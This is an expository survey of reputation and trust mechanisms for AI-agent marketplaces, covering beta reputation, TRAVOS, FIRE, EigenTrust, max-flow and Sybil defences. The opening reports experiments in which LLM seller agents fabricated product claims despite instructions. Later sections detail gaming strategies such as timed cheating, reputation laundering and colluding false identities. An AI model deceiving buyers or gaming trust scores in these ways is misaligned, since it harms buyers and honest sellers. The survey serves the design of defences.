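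The four models tested, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, are all older than the strongest models of 2026. Under competitive pressure, they fabricated attributes 63–80% of the time even when instructed to claim only genuine ones. Of six wordings of the instruction, only a warning that complaints would damage the merchant's reputation made much difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which still fabricated attributes 48% and 43% of the time.

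The platform lowers a merchant's reputation *r*, a number from 0 to 1, by

penalty = *c* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ forgives the complaints that an honest seller would draw anyway. Yang and colleagues estimate that background rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, on the assumption that most sellers are nearly honest, and add a margin. Their τ is 0.075 for a background rate of 5%. The slope λ raises the penalty for well-rated sellers, on the assumption that buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less when misled. At λ = 3.6, each excess complaint costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. The platform cannot learn this slope from complaints, so it has to assume it.

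Compared with five other penalty schemes, the rule gave the best result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under the rule, 96% under three established scoring methods, 91% under a flat penalty, and 89% under the same rule without the tolerance.

The tolerance also gives cheats some room. Yang and colleagues work out the share of jobs a perfectly calculating seller can fabricate without penalty as the margin times the background rate, divided by the gap between the complaint rates for misled and satisfied buyers. With the example market's rates of 60% and 10% and a margin of one half, the share is 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or one job in ten. The language models could not exploit this. Told to stay just under the tolerance without knowing its value, they overshot, fabricated 47–77% of the time, and lost their reputation.

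Honest sellers are probably perfectly protected only when they have many recent jobs. In the example market, an honest seller with 20 recent jobs and a tolerance of 15% would exceed that tolerance by bad luck about 13% of the time.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by diverting sales from merchants with low ratings. On its own, it barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. They fabricated less when the software added a note after each fall in reputation, saying that the merchant's last change was hurting it and should be reversed. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, the fabrication rate fell by 0.57 and 0.62 for the two models that lied most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the others. A neutral note of the same length, added at the same moments, had no effect.

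Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because merchants that could lie without penalty went on lying. This interpretation is only partly convincing. The experiment cannot show whether merchants were responding to lost sales or following the instructions in the note, since no group received the note without a real fall in reputation. The owner would also have to install the note, and would have a reason to do so only if the penalty already made lying unprofitable.

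All the complaints in this market came from real buyers, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work. A rival that paid for false complaints could push an honest seller over the tolerance. Because the penalty is steeper for sellers with good reputations, rivals would gain the most by targeting the most trusted sellers.

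## Turning experience and testimony into a trust estimate

A buyer in the example market should hire a seller only if the chance of honest work is above two thirds. The buyer has to estimate that chance from its own dealings and other buyers' reports. The share of good jobs is a poor estimate when records are short. A seller with 3 good jobs and no bad ones would score 1 and rank above a seller with 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones, although there is much more evidence about the second.

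### Counting good and bad jobs

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from the assumption that each seller does good work with some fixed but unknown probability. Before any evidence, they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *r* good jobs and *s* bad ones, the plausibility of a value *p* is proportional to *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*, a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution. The estimate is its average:

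estimate = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula works as if every seller had started with one good job and one bad one. These imaginary jobs strongly affect the estimate when the seller's record is short, and their effect becomes very small as the record grows.

| Record | Share of good jobs | Estimate | Chance that the true rate is below two thirds | Estimate after one more bad job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
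| No jobs | none | 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 3 good, 0 bad | 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.67 |
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.9 | 0.864 | 1.3% | 0.83 |

A buyer that cares only about its average gain on one job needs only the estimate. It expects to gain 2 from the seller with three good jobs and about 3 from the other, so it would hire either. The amount of evidence matters once the buyer commits to more than one job. If it pays for twenty in advance, the risk that it has committed to a seller it should avoid is 20% with the first seller and 1.3% with the second. The buyer can also use the amount of evidence to decide whether other buyers' reports are worth collecting.

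A stranger starts at 0.5, below the hiring threshold, so newcomers can't get hired unless the market gives them another way in. One good job raises a new seller's score to exactly two thirds. The neutral start is only a default, and a buyer that knows that most sellers in a market are honest could reasonably start higher.

Jøsang and Ismail also let a buyer report a job as half good and half bad, or give a report more weight when the job was worth more.

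### Forgetting old jobs

The formula ignores the order of events, but an owner may change the seller's program or policy. Jøsang and Ismail therefore give older reports less weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the latest job has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on.

If the seller with 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones did the bad ones last, the bad jobs count 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the good ones only 6.88 in total, so the estimate falls from 0.864 to 7.88 ÷ 10.78, or 0.731. If the bad jobs had come first, the estimate would have been 0.881. Forgetting also keeps the weights from adding up to more than 10, so even a seller that has never done a bad job cannot score above 11/12, or 0.917.

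One of Jøsang and Ismail's examples is a seller that receives 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. If old reports keep their full weight, the seller's trust estimate doesn't fall below two thirds until the thirteenth bad report, and it ends at a neutral 0.5. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, which gives older reports less weight, the estimate drops below two thirds at the fourth bad report and ends at 0.14. Forgetting also lets the seller recover sooner, since it then needs only 11 good reports to get back to two thirds instead of 26.

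### Alternating good and bad conduct

A seller that knows the forgetting factor and the hiring threshold can time its cheating so that buyers keep hiring it. Suppose buyers report every job accurately, share all reports, use a forgetting factor of 0.9 and hire any seller whose estimate is at least two thirds. A seller with a long record can then skimp on every fourth job indefinitely. Its estimate falls to 0.674 after each skimped job and recovers to 0.740 over the three honest jobs that follow, so it is highest just before the seller cheats again. The seller earns 21 on every four jobs instead of 16, and buyers gain 1.25 per job instead of 5.

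If all reports count equally, the seller can skimp on large orders and restore its trust estimate by doing three jobs priced at 1 well. Weighting reports by the value of the job, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, prevents this, because those three jobs together count for less than a third as much as one job priced at 10.

Faster forgetting makes alternation less profitable. With no forgetting, the seller could skimp on nearly a third of its jobs. At a factor of 0.8, it can skimp on only one in seven, and at any factor below 0.75 a single skimped job drops even a perfect record below the threshold. However, honest work in this market draws a bad report one time in ten, so honest sellers would keep losing their buyers too.

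*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) replaces the fixed forgetting factor with one that adjusts to how much the agent's behavior has varied. A market could then discount old evidence quickly for erratic sellers and slowly for steady ones, though a seller that alternates on a regular schedule may look steady over a long enough period.

Buyers' choices also limit this strategy. If several honest sellers offer the same price, a buyer that compares scores will prefer them, since an honest seller with one bad report in ten averages about 0.83. The alternating seller needs buyers that accept the first adequate score they find, or it must offer a lower price to attract the others.

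### Adding other buyers' reports

A buyer can combine its own record with a witness's by adding the counts. If it has had 3 good jobs and no bad ones from a seller, and a witness reports 1 good and 5 bad, the total is 4 good and 5 bad, and the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.45. Adding the counts is correct only if each witness reports only its own jobs.

Adding up reports also gives a liar as much influence as an honest witness. To prevent this, Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reputation of the agent that makes it. Under their formula, if a witness has 8 good reports and no bad ones, its claim of 10 bad jobs counts as 4. In the system they sketch, though, a central service discounts feedback by the same reputation that agents earn in trade. This is a weakness when agents both buy and sell, because a seller with an excellent record may have the most to gain from slandering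 a rival.

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, judge a witness by how accurate its earlier reports proved. Their model first uses the beta formula to estimate the seller's rate of good jobs from the buyer's own dealings. It then computes the confidence in that estimate, which is the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of it. With a margin of 0.1, the confidence is 0.86 for a seller with 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones, but only 0.42 for a seller with 3 good jobs and no bad ones. A buyer that wanted a confidence of at least 0.8 would ask witnesses about the second seller but not the first.

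The buyer handles each report in four steps:

1. It converts the witness's counts into an estimate and notes which fifth of the scale from 0 to 1 the estimate falls in.
2. It looks up earlier occasions when the same witness gave an estimate in that fifth, about any seller, and the buyer then dealt with that seller itself. It counts how many of those jobs were good and how many bad.
3. From these counts it calculates the witness's accuracy, ρ, as the probability that the true success rate after such reports lies in the same fifth.
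4. It moves the report towards complete ignorance. The new average is 0.5 + ρ × (*E* − 0.5), where *E* is the witness's estimate, and the new standard deviation is 0.289 + ρ × (σ − 0.289), where σ is the spread of the witness's distribution and 0.289 is the spread when nothing is known. The buyer converts the result back into counts and adds them to its own.

The table applies the method to three witnesses that all report 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones.

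| Buyer's experience of the witness | Accuracy | The report counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 8 similar reports, then 8 good jobs | 0.87 | 10.3 good, 1.6 bad |
| None | 0.20 | 0.8 good, 0.3 bad |
| 8 similar reports, then 4 good and 4 bad jobs | 0.02 | almost nothing |

Adjusting the spread of a report as well as its average guards against witnesses that exaggerate how much they know. In one of Teacy and colleagues' examples, a report of about 200 good and 200 bad jobs lowers an estimate from 0.66 to 0.61. A report of about 5,000 of each has the same average but lowers the estimate to 0.51, and a witness can make either report just as easily.

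To test TRAVOS, Teacy and colleagues simulated a buyer estimating the reliability of 101 sellers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The buyer had never dealt with any of them and consulted 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported their experience as it was, noisy ones added random error, and lying ones reversed it, so that a success rate of 0.9 became 0.1. They compared TRAVOS with a later version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average, and with a buyer that always guessed 0.5.

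With ten liars among the 20 witnesses, both models were more accurate than always guessing 0.5, and TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the beta system throughout. TRAVOS's errors shrank as the buyer gained experience of the witnesses, but the beta system's did not, because it keeps no record of which witnesses have been misleading. When all 20 lied, both models did worse than guessing 0.5, though TRAVOS's errors were smaller. The beta system was slightly more accurate only when every witness was noisy and the buyer had fewer than ten dealings with each, probably because random errors cancel out in an average.

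When half the witnesses lied and the buyer had ten past dealings with each, adding their reports made the buyer's estimates worse for a time than they were from its own experience alone. This no longer happened with twenty past dealings. A buyer in a large open market may never get twenty checkable reports from one witness, and then most reports will count for little, as in the second row of the table.

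The simulated liars lied every time. A witness could instead report truthfully on nineteen sellers and falsely praise one accomplice, and its high accuracy would give the false report weight. TRAVOS also assumes that sellers do not change their conduct, an assumption Teacy and colleagues call unsafe, and it does not discount older evidence. A buyer that used it as published would let the alternating seller skimp on up to one job in three.

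*Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media and its potential for misinformation management* (2021) summarises Zhang and Cohen's different measure for witnesses. A buyer counts how often it and the witness have agreed about other agents, applies the beta formula to those counts, and combines the result with the witness's public standing. Public standing gets less weight as the buyer and witness share more comparable experience. The buyer can therefore assess a witness whose reports it has never tested, but accomplices can manufacture public standing.

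### Four sources of evidence

A buyer that has never met a seller and cannot find anyone who has may still have something to go on. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, combine four sources in a model called FIRE:

- *interaction trust* comes from the buyer's own dealings;
- *role-based trust* comes from rules that the buyer's owner writes, such as "expect complete honesty from agents with the same owner";
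- *witness reputation* comes from other buyers, which the buyer finds by asking a few acquaintances and following their referrals;
- *certified reputation* comes from signed references that the seller collects from past customers and presents itself.

In FIRE, buyers give ratings from −1 to +1, separately for aspects such as quality and honesty. FIRE takes a weighted average of the ratings from each source. The weight of a rating is e^(−*t*/λ), where *t* is its age and λ sets how fast the weight fades. In the experiments, a rating lost half its weight in five rounds. Each source also gets a reliability between 0 and 1, which rises with the total weight of its ratings, by the formula 1 − 0.5^(total weight) at the settings used, and falls when the ratings disagree. The overall score is the average of the four sources' scores, each weighted by the source's reliability times its importance. Huynh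 and colleagues set the importance at 2 for the buyer's own dealings and for roles, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references.

Suppose a buyer has had one good job from a seller, four witnesses report one good job and three bad ones, and the seller presents three glowing references. The buyer's owner has also written a rule that ordinary sellers deliver slightly less than they promise, and has given it a low influence of 0.3. All the ratings are recent.

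| Source | Average rating | Reliability | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dealings | +1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Role | −0.2 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Witnesses | −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| References | +1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The overall score is +0.45. If +1 stands for a good job and −1 for a bad one, this corresponds to a 72% chance of honest work, and the buyer hires. Without the references, the chance would be 66%, just under the threshold. The references changed the decision, but they are the least informative evidence of the four because the seller chose them and would have left out any bad ones. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge this bias and gave references the lowest importance for that reason, but three of them still outweigh the warning here.

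The test of FIRE used a simulated market with 100 providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each group of 500 consumers used a different method for choosing providers, and a consumer gained or lost up to 10 units per interaction. Consumers that chose at random did worst. Those using SPORAS, a centralised system that keeps one fading score for each agent, averaged 3.5 units by their fifth interaction, and those using FIRE averaged 5.1. After ten rounds, FIRE used about 3 ratings per evaluation and SPORAS used nearly 16. FIRE's advantage came partly from the design of the test, in which service got worse with distance, so a consumer's own experience was more relevant to it than a pooled score.

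References made the largest difference early on. Consumers that combined their own experience with witness reports and references reached a stable level of about 6 units in eight interactions, while those without references were still at 2.6 after ten. Huynh and colleagues also varied conditions during the simulation, for example by giving each provider a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type. FIRE's results fell but remained clearly positive.

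All of this assumes that witnesses and referees are willing to help and tell the truth. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and leave the problem of lying to later work. Lying matters most for references, because a seller can get them from accomplices by faking a few deals, and buyers cannot easily find the dissatisfied customers it left out. The gain of several units in early interactions is therefore an upper limit on what references would add in an open market. As a remedy, FIRE's formula for weighting witness reports by age could also include a measure of accuracy like the one in TRAVOS.

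### One score or one per skill

A seller that is excellent at translating documents may be useless at booking freight. FIRE's separate ratings for quality and honesty don't capture this, because quality depends on the job. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study when an agent should have a separate score for each skill and what can go wrong.

The data came from published results on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The 14 agents combined four ways of organising the work with four language models from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are well behind the models of 2026. Each agent had attempted the same 168 tasks across seven apps. The best agent overall succeeded on 48.8% of the tasks. Sending each task to the agent with the best record in that task's app would have raised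 this to 54.2%. Picking the best agent for each task would have raised it to 79.8%, but nobody could do that in advance.

The gain from separate scores is small, and some of it may be luck. Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the best agent for each app and to measure its success. The top agent among 14 on about 24 tasks was probably somewhat lucky, and that luck would not carry over to new tasks. Their other results are consistent with this. When they split the tasks by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 per agent and app, the gain in average score rose from 0.04 to between 0.06 and 0.09. On a harder set with about 48 tasks per agent and app, it fell to 0.01. They attribute the pattern to how closely the agents' skills are related in each set, but luck would also produce larger gains in smaller samples.

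Their simulations, where the true abilities are known, make a stronger case. Separate scores helped when agents differed a lot in what they were good at. Scores based only on an agent's record in one skill were very noisy when that record was short, so Xia and Wang let each skill borrow evidence from related ones:

estimate for skill *k* = Σ (*W* × *n* × *o*) ÷ Σ (*W* × *n*).

The sums run over all skills, *n* is the number of jobs the agent has done in a skill, and *o* is its average result there. *W* is 1 for skill *k* itself, a fraction β for related skills and 0 for the rest. The measure of performance was routing regret, the gap between the true ability of the best available agent and that of the agent chosen. With very different agents and a single job per skill, borrowing results from related skills cut the regret from 0.176 to 0.107. A β of 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit. When the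 skills were unrelated, borrowing did harm unless the system first estimated from the data how closely they were related.

### Laundering a reputation between skills

Suppose a seller has done 20 data-cleaning jobs, all good, and 2 code reviews, one good and one bad. With β at 0.1, each data-cleaning job counts as a tenth of a code review, so the seller's trust estimate for code review is (1 + 2) ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.75. A seller with the same data-cleaning record but no code reviews gets a higher estimate, 2 ÷ 2, or 1.

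An attacker can launder a reputation by building a record in an easy skill and using it to win work in another. Xia and Wang tested this on the AppWorld results, with note-taking as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target. The two skills were closely related among the honest agents, with a correlation of 0.86, and separate scores seemed worth having. The attacker had perfect results in note-taking and no ability with the phone, yet it won every phone task, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. Including the attacker's record in the comparison between separate and single scores made separate scores appear harmful, which could lead a designer to abandon the more useful system.

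The attack takes only one note-taking task. With no results in the target skill, the estimate is (β × *B* × *o*) ÷ (β × *B*), where *B* is the number of note-taking tasks done. β and *B* cancel, leaving *o*, so one perfect task gives the same estimate as 24. Limiting how many tasks count, or how much one skill may borrow from another, therefore doesn't change the estimate.

Xia and Wang tested four defences. Borrowing evidence only between skills that the data show to be related failed, because these two skills are related. Capping the amount of borrowed evidence also failed. A detector that looked for agents with a perfect record in one skill and no record in the target skill identified every attacker without a false alarm, but this helps only if the system acts on it. Refusing to borrow any evidence for an agent that has never done a job in the target skill reduced the attacker's gain to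 zero and left the honest agents' results intact.

An attacker can pass the gate by attempting one phone task and failing it. It then has to outweigh the failure, which took 64 note-taking tasks in the experiment. After two or more failures, 64 were not enough. But the formula depends only on the ratio of note-taking tasks to failures, so 128 tasks would outweigh two failures. A patient attacker could complete that many if each task took little enough effort.

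The beta model offers another defence that Xia and Wang did not test. If every estimate begins with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one, β and *B* no longer cancel, so one perfect task in the cheap skill gives the attacker an estimate of only 0.52. The attacker would need 67 such tasks to match an honest agent with 22 good phone jobs out of 24, whose estimate is 0.885. Unlike the gate, this defence still gives an honest agent some credit when it first turns to a related skill, which is when borrowing is most useful.

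Both defences rely on results that a program can check, and Xia and Wang limit their claims to such tasks. For translation or summarising, the only evidence is what buyers report. An attacker could then pass the gate without failing a job, by ordering work from itself under a second name and reporting that it was excellent.

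## Limiting what false identities and colluding groups can gain

A rule requiring receipts does little against a seller that praises itself under a second name. Another kind of defence examines where the praise comes from. A hundred agents that praise one another but have never satisfied anybody outside their group give an outsider little reason to trust them. Methods built on this idea treat ratings as links in a network and compute an agent's score from the links that lead to it. They handle a hundred false identities with one owner the same way as a hundred real agents that collude, which is useful because nobody can tell from the links alone who owns which agent.

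### How EigenTrust computes a score

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks, in which people's computers, called peers, downloaded files from strangers and some strangers supplied fakes. It gives each agent a global score. An agent's ratings count in proportion to its own score, so all the scores have to be computed together:

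1. Each agent subtracts the bad jobs from the good ones for every partner it has dealt with, and replaces negative results with 0.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its ratings add up to 1.
3. All agents start with equal scores.
4. In each round, every agent passes its whole score to the agents it has rated, in proportion to its ratings. What an agent receives is its new score.
5. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing.

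The division in the second step prevents an agent from gaining influence by reporting a million good jobs. It also discards information, because a partner that cheated and one the agent has never met both get 0.

Suppose agents A, B and C in the example market both buy and sell. A has had three good jobs from B and one from C, so it gives B 0.75 and C 0.25. B has had one good job from each of the others and gives each 0.5. C has had good jobs only from A and gives it 1. In each round, A receives half of B's score and all of C's.

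| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.328 | 0.250 |
| Limit | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

Each round multiplies the list of scores by the same table of ratings. The scores converge to an eigenvector of that table, which gave the method its name.

### Two colluders and a few trusted peers

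If two more agents, D and E, rate only each other and nobody else has rated either of them, they pass their starting scores back and forth. Their combined score always stays at 0.4, and each outranks B and C without having done a job for anyone.

If D does one good job for C, C then gives A 0.8 and D 0.2. A little score flows to D in every round and none flows back, so D and E eventually hold all of it.

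EigenTrust prevents this by reserving a share *a* of the total score in each round for a few pre-trusted peers, such as the founders of the network. The remaining 1 − *a* circulates as before. The table shows the final scores if A is the only pre-trusted agent.

| Case | A | B | C | D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rates D or E, *a* = 0 | 0.253 | 0.189 | 0.158 | 0.400 |
| Nobody rates D or E, *a* = 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0 |
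| C rates D, *a* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C rates D, *a* = 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.214 | 0.168 | 0.302 |

With *a* = 0.1 and no outside support, the colluders' score shrinks by a tenth each round toward zero. With C's single rating, they hold 30% of the total. C passes them only about 0.030 per round, but each unit stays in the pair for ten rounds on average, so they accumulate ten times that amount. If D had instead given its whole rating to A, D's score would have been 0.041.

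The multiple is 1/*a* no matter how many identities the colluders create, so a larger *a* limits them more. At *a* = 0.5, D and E together get under 3%, but A gets 61%, and the scores mostly reflect which agents the designer picked. Spreading the reserved share evenly over all agents would avoid picking anyone, but it would give every new false identity a portion.

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated file-sharing networks. Some malicious peers supplied fake files on their own, and others formed groups that rated each other highly. In further tests, attackers mixed good files with fakes, or some supplied only good files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices. EigenTrust greatly reduced the share of fake downloads. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the attackers followed fixed scripts instead of searching for the best response to the algorithm.

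The pre-trusted peers are a small central authority. Somebody has to choose them, and a colluder among them would be guaranteed some score. For this reason, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) does not count EigenTrust as fully distributed.

### Why an open system cannot keep false identities out

In 2002, John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, named the Sybil attack, in which one party joins a system under many identities. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Systems without such an authority therefore can't rely on keeping false identities out, even though that would be simpler than limiting what they can gain.

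If a system admits any identity that solves a computing puzzle, the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with ten times that member's computing power can pass as ten members. This limit holds only if everybody solves the puzzle at the same time. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each new identity.

Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either. If admission requires five members to vouch, an attacker that gets five identities in can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

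Entry fees and deposits are resource tests of the same kind. They make false identities expensive, which may be enough to deter whitewashing, but a rich attacker can still buy many. The remaining option is to accept false identities and limit what they can achieve.

### Copying the whole network

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that give every agent the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so renaming the agents does not change their scores. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its position by creating false identities and inventing ratings among them.

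The proof works by copying the rating graph. In the three-agent example without pre-trusted peers, C ranks below A. C creates three false identities, A′, B′ and C′, and makes them rate one another exactly as A, B and C do, so it needs no ratings from outside agents. The network now has two identical halves, and a symmetric function gives matching agents the same score, so A′ ties with A. C controls A′, so it has moved from last place to a tie for first. With ten copies of the graph, it would control ten of the eleven agents at the top.

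Any defence therefore has to treat some agent as special. EigenTrust uses the same pre-trusted peers for everyone. With personalized scores, each buyer can be the starting point for its own trust calculation, so no authority has to choose one.

Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. They considered scores that combine the values of separate paths of ratings from the observer to the agent:

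- Making a path longer must not raise its value, so an attacker gains nothing by adding false identities in a chain.
- Adding a path must not lower the score.
- Splitting one path into two must not raise their combined value, so an attacker gains nothing by placing false identities side by side.

These conditions stop an agent from raising its own score, but it may still be able to overtake others by lowering theirs. It cannot do this if the score is the value of the single best path, because the best path of any agent ranked above the attacker does not pass through the attacker.

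### Capping the gain with maximum flow

Maximum flow, which meets the three conditions, treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is how far one agent trusts another. An agent's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the observer through all the pipes. This flow can never exceed the total capacity of any cut, which is a set of pipes that separates the observer from the agent.

Suppose a buyer trusts agent X for five prepaid jobs and agent Y for four. An attacker has done some honest work, so X trusts it for two jobs and Y for one. The attacker creates a hundred false identities and claims to trust each of them for a thousand jobs. Any flow from the buyer to these identities has to pass through the links from X and Y to the attacker, which have a total capacity of 3, so no false identity can score above 3, regardless of how many there are or what they claim about one another.

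This caps the score of each identity, but not the sum of the scores. If the buyer computes every score separately, a hundred identities each have a score of 3, and each can ask for three prepaid jobs. The buyer can prevent this by deducting each order from every link its flow used. After three jobs, the links from X and Y to the attacker are empty and all the other identities score 0.

| False identities | Score of each at the start | Prepaid jobs without deduction | Prepaid jobs with deduction |
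|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 3 |

If each buyer keeps its own account of the links, the attacker can take three jobs from every buyer that trusts X and Y. In a credit network, the agents along the path pay each other in IOUs. X and Y bear the loss if the attacker does not pay its debt, so the cap of three applies to all buyers together. An attacker that vouches for its own false identities only takes on their debts.

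Cheating can still be profitable under a cap. If every honest job earned credit for one prepaid job, an attacker could skimp on one job for each honest one. On average, it would earn 6.5 per job instead of 4, and buyers would lose 2.5 per job. Buyers break even only when there are two honest jobs for each skimped one, so credit has to grow much more slowly than honest work.

Under maximum flow, an agent can also use false identities to lower another agent's score. Suppose a buyer trusts agent V for 2 and agent W for 1, and V trusts W for 2. W scores 3 and V scores 2. V can split into two unlinked identities, one that receives the buyer's trust and one that trusts W. W's score then falls to 1, and V's first identity overtakes it with a score of 2. Stannat and colleagues describe maximum flow as safe against this kind of overtaking. That is true under their definition of an attack, in which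 the attacker adds identities and links but leaves its existing links unchanged.

### The price of believing a recommendation

The three false jobs in the example were possible because the buyer accepted X's and Y's recommendations. If agents relied only on direct experience, false identities would gain nothing, but strangers could never deal with each other. Sven Seuken and David Parkes studied how far a system can allow transitive trust, in which an agent trusts its partners' partners.

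In *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, Seuken and Parkes (2011) consider systems in which agents work for one another without payment, as in file sharing. An agent's score rises when it works for others and falls when it uses their work. They note that false identities are especially dangerous in these systems because a false identity with a good score can collect work itself. A website owner, by contrast, may create dummy pages that link to the site but has no use for a high rank for the dummies.

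A mechanism is provably open to an attack with unlimited gain if it meets four conditions. First, agents that have never dealt with anybody do not affect other agents' scores. Second, scores do not depend on agents' names. Third, no agent gains by misreporting its own dealings. Fourth, in some situations, one good report by a known agent raises an unknown agent's score above the default.

The proof resembles Cheng and Friedman's. Agent I trusts agent J. When a stranger, K, works for J and J truthfully reports it, agent I becomes willing to work for K. J could instead have created a false identity, S, and reported the same work from S. Agent I cannot tell S from K, so it works for S too, and J can do this again with another identity.

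Stannat and colleagues found that Seuken and Parkes had wrongly treated the attack as requiring no work, although J must first have done real work for I to become trusted. If that work is counted, a single false identity gives only a limited return. Seuken and Parkes agreed with this correction in correspondence. The impossibility result holds again if the mechanism also ensures that adding a second false identity beside the first does not reduce the first one's score. J can then create any number of identities for the same initial work, as with the hundred identities in the maximum-flow example before the buyer deducted orders.

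A later paper by Seuken and Parkes had already moved in this direction. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, count the initial work and distinguish two strengths of transitive trust. Under the strong form, a trusted agent can recommend any number of newcomers, and each of them will receive work. Under the weak form, it can count on this for only one. They showed that, for mechanisms that ignore names and uninvolved agents:

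- strong transitive trust and truthful reporting together always allow attacks with unlimited gain;
- weak transitive trust and truthful reporting can rule out unlimited gain, but always leave some limited gain;
- a mechanism with weak transitive trust can rule out even limited gain if it gives up truthful reporting.

They gave a mechanism for each of the last two cases. The mechanism that limits the gain reduces the observer's trust in the agents whose reports led it to do the work. Once that trust is used up, further recommendations have no effect. The mechanism that removes the gain deducts credit from J whenever an agent that J recommended receives work. J then has nothing to gain from inventing S, but it also loses credit when it tells the truth about K, so honest agents have a reason to keep good partners to themselves.

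Requiring several recommendations helps against an attacker with few false identities. In their 2011 paper, Seuken and Parkes compute an agent's score repeatedly, each time leaving out a different group of up to *K* agents, and keep the lowest result. An attacker with no more than *K* false identities cannot then gain without limit, because one of the calculations leaves out all of those identities. In a market of 100 agents with *K* = 2, this takes 5,051 calculations for each score. The method also ignores any seller that only one or two agents have recommended, which in a large market will be most of the sellers a buyer looks up.

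Stannat and colleagues list properties that together keep the return on false identities finite. The most important is that identities placed side by side must not score more in total than one of them would alone. EigenTrust's division of ratings has this effect, because each agent has only one unit of rating to share among all the agents it recommends. The division also disadvantages honest agents, since a buyer who has had excellent work from ten sellers can give each only a tenth of its support.

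Their guarantee concerns scores, which may be a poor guide to what an attacker can take. In one version of PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages, all scores add up to no more than 1, so an attacker's total score cannot exceed 1. Stannat and colleagues point out that an attacker can still use false identities to obtain unlimited work, because buyers go by who ranks highest, not by the size of the score.

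### Human friendships as a barrier

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), by Haifeng Yu, Phillip Gibbons, Michael Kaminsky and colleagues, take their links from human relationships instead of past deals. An attacker can create any number of identities, but to link one to an honest member it must persuade a real person to befriend that identity. There should therefore be few such links, which Yu and colleagues called attack edges.

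In SybilGuard, each member sends out a route that goes from friend to friend. Members forward routes by a fixed rule, so two routes that enter a member by the same link leave by the same link and stay together from then on. A member accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. Two honest members' routes will probably cross if the routes are long enough. Routes from false identities must pass through the few attack edges, the links between false identities and honest members. The routes merge there, so only a limited number of false identities can present distinct routes to the honest side.

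For a network of *n* honest members, SybilGuard admits on the order of √*n* × log *n* false identities per attack edge. SybilLimit reduces this to the order of log *n* by using many short routes instead of one long route. In experiments with a million members, the reduction was about 200-fold. Yu and colleagues showed that no method of this kind could do much better than SybilLimit.

Both assume that honest members are so well connected that a short random route can end up almost anywhere. Abedelaziz Mohaisen and colleagues measured real social networks in 2010 and found that the routes often need to be much longer than the designers had supposed. Members of a small, isolated community may look like false identities to everyone else.

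The two methods also decide only whom to admit, so a real person with many friends can still run a seller that delivers less than it should. Applying them to software agents means linking each agent to its human owner, since an agent can accept a million friend requests without giving anything up. Seuken and Parkes observe that many markets have no such relationships to draw on.

### Letting trust fade with distance

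In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) use ratings from dealings between agents. They start from a conjecture that no reputation system can cover every kind of contribution, do without trusted parties and completely resist false identities all at once. They therefore accept that false identities will get some score, and try to limit the gain from them.

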